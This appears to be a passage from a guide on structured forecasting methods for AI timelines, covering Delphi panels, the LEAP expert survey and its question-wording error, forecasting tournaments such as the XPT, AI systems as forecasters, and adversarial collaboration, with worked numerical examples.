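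| Delphi compared with | Delphi did better | Delphi did worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining separate estimates | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

The evidence that Delphi improves on combining separate estimates is stronger than the evidence that it improves on group discussion. If Delphi had no real advantage, it would win at least 12 of the 14 untied comparisons with combined estimates less than 1% of the time, but at least five of the six with group discussion about 11% of the time. The counts don't show how large the improvements were, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured group methods. Armstrong's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999) adds that there are few validation studies.

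Two experiments suggest that panellists should see reasons as well as numbers. In a 1974 marketing experiment, Roger Best showed one group the median and range of its estimates, and showed another group its members' reasons as well. The group that saw reasons was significantly more accurate on one of the two questions. In 1996, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared people who saw only the median, only reasons, or no feedback before answering again. Those who saw reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move closer to the truth. The others made larger changes, which didn't tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

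This evidence is modest, and none of it concerns AI. But it fits the experiments on social influence, where seeing other people's estimates made answers more alike without reliably making them more accurate.

### A panel that converges without arguing

Suppose seven panellists forecast when AI will be able to do any remote job. The table gives their first estimates and two possible sets of estimates for the next round.

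| Panellist | First estimate | After seeing only the median | After seeing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2030 | 2028 |
| B | 2029 | 2031 | 2029 |
| C | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 |
| D | 2033 | 2033 | 2033 |
| E | 2038 | 2036 | 2038 |
| F | 2045 | 2038 | 2045 |
| G | 2060 | 2045 | 2042 |
| **Median** | **2033** | **2033** | **2036** |
| **Earliest to latest** | **32 years** | **15 years** | **17 years** |

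In the median-only round, the gap between the earliest and latest estimates falls by more than half while the median stays at 2033, even though nobody has heard an argument. An organiser could truthfully write that the panel had converged on 2033 after two rounds, but readers would wrongly assume that the panellists had persuaded each other.

D started at the median and stayed there, while everyone else moved between 40% and 67% of the way towards it. People who were weighing arguments would be unlikely to move so uniformly.

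Reporting the mean would be even more misleading. It falls from between 2037 and 2038 to 2035 only because the late forecasters started further from the median and so had further to move, but readers could conclude that the panel had learned AI was coming sooner.

In the last column, G realises they had been counting physical work, which isn't part of the question, and moves from 2060 to 2042. Another panellist persuades C that some remote jobs need years of experience that AI can't easily get from training data, and C moves to 2036. The other five read the same reasons and explain why they haven't changed their minds. The remaining gap is 17 years, about the same as in the median-only round, so readers can't tell from the amount of convergence whether anybody exchanged arguments.

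The organiser can show the difference by publishing a table like this one, with each panellist's reason for changing or not changing their forecast. If most of the reasons amount to "closer to the group", readers should use the first-round spread instead of the final one. With twenty or more panellists, the organiser can also show a random half only the median before showing everyone the reasons. If that half converges as much before seeing the reasons as the other half does after seeing them, the reasons probably had little effect.

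*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977) suggests judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine from avoidable uncertainty, which is a good standard for the result. G's misreading was avoidable, but the 17-year gap between A and F looks genuine, so the report should describe it in as much detail as the median.

If panellists give full probability distributions, a single summary curve can hide how much they disagree. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends shading the area that covers the middle half of the individual curves, so that readers can see the spread.

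### LEAP, a panel that isn't trying to agree

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys the same people every month instead of taking them through several rounds on one question. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

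The institute hoped to recruit from lists of about 4,000 people in the four professions, and 280 of them, or 7%, took part. The share was lowest for industry, at 3.5%. The institute reweights the answers so that the panel resembles its original lists, which leaves the main conclusions unchanged. However, reweighting can only correct for traits the institute can observe, such as profession, and not for any greater interest in AI forecasting among those who joined.

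LEAP differs from Delphi in several ways. Panellists aren't shown a summary of each other's answers and asked to revise their own, though they can compare their forecasts with the group's once the institute publishes the results. The institute also pays more for accurate forecasts, using scoring rules that reward people for stating their true beliefs, so it has to ask questions that can eventually be settled. LEAP doesn't seek a consensus, and the institute plans to repeat questions over the years to see whose views change.

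Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Their own uncertainty contributes a variance of 10² = 100. Each forecast also centres 10 years from the average of 2050, so disagreement contributes another 100, and each source accounts for half of the total. Across LEAP's early questions, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. If discussion had brought every expert to the same central estimate without making anyone more certain, about half of the variation would have remained.

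Profession explains little of the disagreement, as differences between the four groups of experts were small and rarely statistically significant. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. An organiser who recruits two economists, two engineers and two policy analysts may therefore get six similar forecasts. It is safer to ask candidates roughly what date they would forecast before choosing them.

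### What LEAP found on AGI

LEAP's eighth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, defined AGI quite strictly. To count as AGI, a commercial AI system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The headline medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters assume that this happens. The experts' conditional forecast also put 25% on dates up to 2039 and 75% on dates up to 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives rough unconditional figures:

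- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The experts' unconditional median is therefore somewhere in the late 2050s. Someone whose own median is earlier than the published 2050 will underestimate their disagreement with the panel if they compare the two dates, unless their median also excludes futures without AGI.

The groups differed more on the narrower question of when AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters have generally expected slightly less AI progress than experts, so their earlier date here is a reason not to treat either group as consistently more cautious.

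The survey also repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by importance. Experts who answered both times raised their average by 0.20 points, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. Of all the participants who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. A survey of new people each time would have shown a similar small rise in the average, but not these individual changes. An interviewer could learn a lot by asking people who moved more than a point in either direction what they had seen in the nine months between surveys.

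### What the written reasons add

LEAP panellists also explain their forecasts. In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters wrote over 600,000 words of explanation, and members of the public wrote more than a million.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, on the late-2025 survey, describes deep disagreement behind similar forecasts. The median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth about $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. Some forecasters attributed the high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to greatly raise companies' revenue without more staff. Similarly, some thought AI would keep tech companies from hiring beginners, while others thought the wider economy would.

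As with Ann and Bob's shared 2033, the conflicting explanations imply different forecasts for something else. If the valuations come from a bubble, revenue per employee should lag far behind them, but if agents are doing the work, revenue per employee should rise too. The organiser can ask the whole panel to forecast it in the next round. LEAP does something similar with some open questions. For example, it asked panellists to list AI's cognitive limitations and turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey.

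Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers need "structured disagreement" more than consensus, and want to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. Sorting a panel's written reasons under those three headings is a simple way to start.

### When 23% wasn't a probability

The institute's first LEAP report, in November 2025, stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard (2025) looked up the question behind these figures. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened.

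The answer to that question is a share of votes. Bouchard compared it with an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a far greater than 55% chance of winning the election.

Suppose a panellist thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it anyway if it isn't. If they give rapid progress a 23% chance, the share they should expect is

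0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

If a panellist with the same opinion of the panel answered 23%, they would personally give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. The published figure could therefore have greatly overstated how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

Nobody knows how large the error in the LEAP survey is, because many panellists may have answered a simpler question than the one it asked. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to predict, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that even the report mixed up three questions. The survey asked for a share of votes, but a footnote in the report described this as the probability of how the panel would vote, and the main text presented the result as the probability of rapid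 progress.

The correction took about three weeks. One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard on the forum and quickly agreed to add that each scenario was only the "best matching" of the three, but defended calling the figures probabilities. Bouchard could not persuade the institute otherwise and asked titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, for help. By 2 December the institute had changed both the report and its forum announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid".

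The institute asked about the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Nobody could then score a direct forecast, but the votes could still be counted. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the error did not greatly affect its five main findings. titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood, but thought the question mattered more than most because only a handful of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general. titotal recommended asking panellists directly for the probability of rapid progress, then adding a question about the panel's votes that the institute could score.

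Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario might have led panellists to expect more progress than they otherwise would have, because it included household robots that load dishwashers and AI that could handle about half of day-long freelance programming jobs. The report's author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The disagreement remains unsettled, but the institute could find out how much the scenarios matter by giving a random half of the panel a slowest scenario in which AI barely improves.

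The AGI question from 2026 has a milder version of the voting problem. It asks for a probability, but the probability is that most panellists will agree AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the panel will take ten years to agree that it exists would answer 2050, as would someone who expects AGI in 2050 and immediate agreement. Asking separately when AGI will arrive would reveal their ten-year disagreement.

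## Running a forecasting tournament with debate

LEAP's panellists earn more for accurate forecasts but never have to defend them to someone who disagrees. In a forecasting tournament with debate, participants give probabilities on questions whose answers will become known, the organisers reward accuracy, and teammates have to give each other reasons. Unlike in a survey, someone who repeats an opinion picked up from a forum loses points if it is wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recommends the method partly as a way to improve public debate. Everyone answers the same questions under the same rules, so outsiders can see who is more accurate on which topics.

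### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, began sponsoring a forecasting tournament on world events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. Five university groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project won the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran on its own volunteers during the tournament.

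In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to different conditions. Some got no training and others got about 45 minutes. The most effective version of the training taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some people worked alone, some also worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and some discussed the questions in teams of up to 25. For the second year, the researchers took the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12.

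The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. This version of the score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
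| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the average score by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and both together by 28%. The superforecasters' score was about half that of untrained people working alone.

Seeing other people's forecasts helped less than talking with other forecasters. In the middle period of the first year, untrained people who saw the spread of forecasts scored 0.39, against 0.40 for those who saw nothing and 0.33 for those in teams (lower is better). This fits the Delphi experiments in which sharing reasons was more useful than sharing medians. However, the teams had also had some coaching in constructive criticism, so discussion may not explain all of their advantage.

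It is also unclear how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if the first year had been luck. But all of them joined elite teams, so there were no equally good forecasters in ordinary teams to compare them with. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

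These results come from short-term questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. A question about AGI by the end of 2035 would stay open for about nine years, over thirty times the average. Even on these questions, the superforecasters' scores were more than three times worse in a question's first week than in its last. Nobody knows how much of their advantage would remain on a nine-year question.

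A single outcome can also make good forecasters look bad. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

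### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on much longer-range questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October and had 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some would have answers within two years, and others not until 2100. According to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

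About 42% of the experts in the XPT had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore also tested what happens when an insular community has to argue with outsiders.

The organisers' call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The work had four stages:

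1. Participants forecast alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, with experts and superforecasters kept apart, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to debate each other.
4. Each team read another team's forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise again.

The organisers gave prizes for good explanations as well as accurate forecasts. They wanted people to persuade each other in the right direction, which a payment rule can encourage. Suppose an argument moves a teammate's forecast from 20% to 50%. On the simpler 0-to-1 scale, the teammate's Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.25 if the event happens and worsens from 0.04 to 0.25 if it doesn't. If the organiser pays the arguer in proportion to the improvement, and deducts money when the score worsens, nobody has a reason to win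 arguments for the wrong side.

### Scoring answers that nobody will know for decades

That rule doesn't work for a question about 2100, because the organisers would have to wait until then to pay anyone. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted these answers best got the highest scores.

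Reciprocal scoring can reward careful thought about the question itself. If two groups can't communicate and each has to guess the other's answer, the best clue they share is the evidence. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers became known, randomly assigning some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring. Forecasters under the two scoring methods were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works over decades.

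Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for knowing a group's mistakes. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, but correctly expects the group to say 5%, gets full marks for predicting 5% and no credit if their own 30% turns out to be more accurate. In the XPT, superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, and in both groups people with high scores gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, treats this as a possible reason to trust the lower estimates, but points out that superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting experts' answers. Their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts together.

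LessWrong regulars would have the same advantage in guessing LessWrong's median. An organiser can remove this advantage by scoring people only on how well they predict the other side's forecasts. A high score then shows that someone understands a view they reject, which is half of the test for real disagreement.

### Millions of words and few changed minds

Participants wrote more than five million words, but the two sides ended up about as far apart as they had started. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. Avital Morris, in another post written with the institute, says the organisers had expected debate to bring such forecasts together. It did not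 do so on the questions that divided participants most.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a psychological explanation: people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to embarrass them by proving them wrong. In support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

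In the comments on the institute's announcement, participants gave more mundane reasons. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, and said feedback often took over a week, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. They also never felt connected to their team, a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Others blamed dropouts, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

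Better organisation would probably have helped, but a later study that paired concerned and sceptical participants for more intensive discussion also found little convergence. The disagreement therefore looks real, in that it survived months of argument. The XPT couldn't soon show who was right, because experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions that were meant to give early warning of the long-run risks.

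A survey after the tournament narrowed down what the groups disagreed about. The superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, which rose to 1% when they were told to assume AGI by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption therefore narrowed the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold. Only about 23 experts answered, but the groups seem to have disagreed more about what AGI would do than about when it would arrive. Their extinction forecasts were therefore a poor measure of how much they disagreed about dates.

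### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse.

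Both groups had expected AI progress to be much slower than it was. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Christiano and Yudkowsky also bet on the same Olympiad question.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
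| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the four outcomes probably favour the experts by a ratio much closer to 3 or 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1, which is roughly what multiplying the four ratios would give. Multiplying them assumes the outcomes were independent, but all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved quickly. Neither group forecast well. On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was about 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

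The climate questions give some reason to doubt that the experts' lead on AI came from better insight. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts also overestimated direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. In both fields, experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The experts may have understood AI better, or specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own subjects, and four AI outcomes are too few to tell which.

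Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Short-run accuracy had no clear connection with views about long-run risk, so the scores can't be used to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

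### What outsiders add to an insular group

Inviting superforecasters to counter a community's groupthink would have produced plenty of disagreement in the XPT, but it would have made the near-term AI forecasts worse. Averaging the superforecasters' and experts' probabilities for Olympiad gold gives about 5.5%, compared with 8.6% for the experts alone. Averaging helps most when people err in opposite directions, but both groups' forecasts were too low.

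The superforecasters had earned their title on questions where dramatic change within a few months is rare. Expecting little change works well on such questions, but it leads to large errors when a technology is improving quickly. Some of their longer-range forecasts may still prove right. In the XPT they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%, and that question is still open. Superforecasters have also changed their minds since 2022. By 2026, those on LEAP had a slightly earlier median for AGI than its experts did.

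Outsiders are still worth inviting, because they will question assumptions that everyone on a forum shares. But anyone writing a timeline forecast should ask them for their reasons and for probabilities on near-term AI questions before giving their dates any weight. If two outsiders both say 2060, the one who predicted the past two years of AI progress well is a much more useful critic than the one who was surprised every few months.

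### A tournament for one forecast

An author could test a single timeline forecast with a dozen participants in a few months, although some of the scores would take longer. This doesn't require 169 people or $10,000 payments.

1. The author writes 20 to 30 questions that will resolve within two years and on which the forecast implies a view, such as METR's time horizon at the end of next year. They add two or three about the milestone itself.
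2. An organiser tries the questions on a few people with early and late timelines, and drops those that both camps answer alike. If one camp says 70% and the other 30%, a "yes" favours the first by 2.3 to 1. If they say 52% and 48%, it would take about 11 independent outcomes in the same direction to count as much.
3. Participants forecast alone and write down their reasons. They then join teams of four or five that include both camps, and talk on calls instead of in comment threads.
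4. The organiser pays for accuracy on the short questions, and for arguments that improved other people's scores.
5. On the milestone questions, each camp predicts the other camp's median and earns a smaller prize for getting close.
6. As answers arrive, the organiser compares everyone with the two simple rules, no change and a continued trend. A forecaster who can't beat the trend on AI questions hasn't yet shown any special insight into AI.

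### AI systems as outside forecasters

An author can now also ask an AI system, which costs far less than a panel of superforecasters and can answer any number of questions. On ordinary short-range questions, the best systems forecast about as well as the best people.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from public data series and from forecasting platforms and markets. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, had also overtaken them on the market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

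Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project's experiments showed that people forecast better in teams. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the criticism is fair, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 scores grows less reliable over time.

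Another problem is that forecasters can copy the market prices they are shown. The company cites the institute's earlier finding that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price it had been given. A high score on these questions may therefore mostly show that a forecaster stayed close to a good market price.

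Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten the bots by a large margin in all of the platform's quarterly contests. In July, Alexander estimated in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best AI systems would match top professionals in about six months. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters already equalled or beat top humans on ordinary questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, which both people and bots enter.

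These contests don't test the kind of question that matters most for timelines. Many timeline forecasts are conditional, for example on there being no deliberate slowdown. Alexander also reported that in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Human and AI forecasters also keep underestimating AI progress. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve one by the end of the year.

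Most conditional forecasts never get a score because their conditions don't come true. If each condition has a 5% chance of coming true, an organiser needs about 2,000 questions to score 100 answers. Even then, the answers don't show what the condition caused. For example, a slowdown might follow an accident that would have delayed AGI anyway. Researchers at the institute are trying to address both problems using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then compare an AI's conditional forecasts with what happens across the replays. Real AI development is much harder to predict than a game, but the experiment could show how much less accurate a system is on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

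Long-range forecasts have no such shortcut. To score an AI's nine-year forecast today, we would need one made in 2017, when no AI could have written it. Prompting a current model to forecast as if it were 2017 doesn't work well, because its training data covers what happened next.

An AI forecaster has probably read LessWrong, so if it gives a median of 2031, it may be repeating the forecast it is supposed to check, just as the model on ForecastBench repeated market prices. An author can test for this by asking the AI twice, once with access to published timelines and once with only the underlying data, such as benchmark results and spending on chips. If the date changes a lot, the first answer relied mostly on the published timelines. If it doesn't, both answers may still rely on timelines the model learned in training, so its reasons deserve more attention than its date.

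## Setting up an adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree write the questions together, whereas in the XPT the organisers wrote them and the participants argued about the answers. They look for evidence that would change their minds and agree in advance how they will interpret it, usually with the help of a neutral arbiter. The method suits a forecaster who has already found a serious opponent, perhaps through a red team or a Delphi panel, and wants to know exactly where the two of them disagree.

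### The argument about Linda

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drafted the first version of the protocol. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) revised it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* after trying it on a dispute of their own. Years earlier, Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described to people a woman named Linda, who was bright, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

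Ralph Hertwig thought this mistake would disappear if researchers worded the question clearly and asked how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does on a guest list, so Hertwig proposed "bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman accepted the new wording but predicted that people would still make the mistake. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each group of students estimated the number for only one description, and the table shows their average answers out of 100.

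| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Students also judge one unrelated job | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2. No other items (Hertwig's proposal) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3. Five other items, ranked first (Kahneman's proposal) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman's prediction. Hertwig suspected that the unrelated job had distorted the answers, and when they removed it, the results matched his own prediction, which completely surprised Kahneman. Kahneman then proposed adding more items, and the mistake came back, which supported his theory. They never agreed on the explanation, but both accepted that people judge a description differently when they have to compare it with others. None of the three had expected this to matter so much.

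The entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in FORRT's database of replications lists one later attempt to repeat the work, with mixed results. People again made the mistake with Linda, and the ambiguity of "and" didn't explain it, which favours Kahneman. They didn't make it with James, a second character from the original experiments.

Mellers and her co-authors called their method new. They withdrew that claim in an *Erratum* (2001) after Edwin Locke told them he had already done something similar with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

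### A protocol for forecasters

The 2001 protocol is for laboratory experiments, but most of it also works for a timeline forecast.

1. The author finds an opponent whose probability for the same milestone is very different, and who is curious about why. If the best-known critic refuses, one of the critic's colleagues may accept.
2. They appoint an arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter keeps the records, settles arguments about wording, and may publish the results even if one side pulls out.
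3. They agree on the milestone, the date, any conditions and who will judge the outcome.
4. Each explains the other's view until the other accepts the explanation.
5. Each proposes cruxes that will have an answer within two or three years. For each crux, both write down how likely it is, and how likely the milestone would be if the crux happened and if it didn't.
6. They fix the evidence in advance by naming the source that will settle each crux. Each also writes down how they would interpret an answer they didn't expect.
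7. They publish a joint report by an agreed deadline. It includes a section by each of them, of a length set in advance, on what remains in dispute.

The second half of step six is easy to skip. Someone who expects slow progress, for example, might respond to a surprising benchmark result by saying the benchmark was never a good measure. If they think so, they should tell the arbiter in writing before the result arrives. Mellers and colleagues also advise both sides to accept from the start that the first test will settle nothing, and to let each side propose one more test. Forecasters can do the same by each adding a crux after the first one resolves.

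*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) collects advice from 29 scholars who had taken part in such projects. Most found them harder than ordinary research, mainly because they had to agree on methods before starting, but serious personal conflict was rare. Arbiters helped prevent it by pausing heated meetings and sometimes negotiating with each side in separate emails. One arbiter hid from herself which results belonged to which experimental condition until she had finished the analysis.

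Agreeing on a test can also make the test less useful. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness. The researchers wanted experiments for which every theory made a prediction, which can lead to compromise tests that have little to do with what the theories are about. Two AI forecasters might similarly settle on next year's benchmark scores because both have a view on them, even though no score would change either forecaster's date. They can avoid this by working out how much each crux would change their forecasts before they adopt it.

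### The 2023 study of AI risk

The XPT's organisers tried adversarial collaboration on AI after the tournament failed to bring the two sides together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports on the study, which had 22 participants and ran in April and May 2023. It was about risk rather than timelines, and its main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse so severe that the population or the economy stays tiny for at least a million years.

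Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were safety researchers and generalists who were concerned about AI. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read arguments for AI risk and questioned outside experts.

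The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Even this small convergence exaggerates the effect of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and these three might have changed their estimates without talking to any sceptics.

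Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. When participants listed the best arguments for each side at the end, their lists for the other side mostly matched what that side had written for itself. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Each group treated a different outcome as the default, and the sceptics seem not to have noticed that the concerned group did this too.

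### Scoring a crux

The study used two measures of how good a crux is. "Value of information" is how much one person expects the answer to change their own forecast. "Value of discrimination" is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts.

Suppose A and B are forecasting whether AGI will arrive by 2030. A thinks a proposed crux is 50% likely to happen, and B thinks it is 20% likely.

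| | A's probability of AGI by 2030 | B's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| If the crux happens | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| If it doesn't | 35% | 5% | 30 points |

Both would change their forecasts substantially, so this is a crux for each of them, but if it happens, they will be further apart than before. On average, A should expect a gap of 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 30 = 42.5 points afterwards, and B a gap of 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 30 = 35 points. Both should therefore expect the answer to narrow their disagreement on average, though A thinks it equally likely to widen or narrow the gap.

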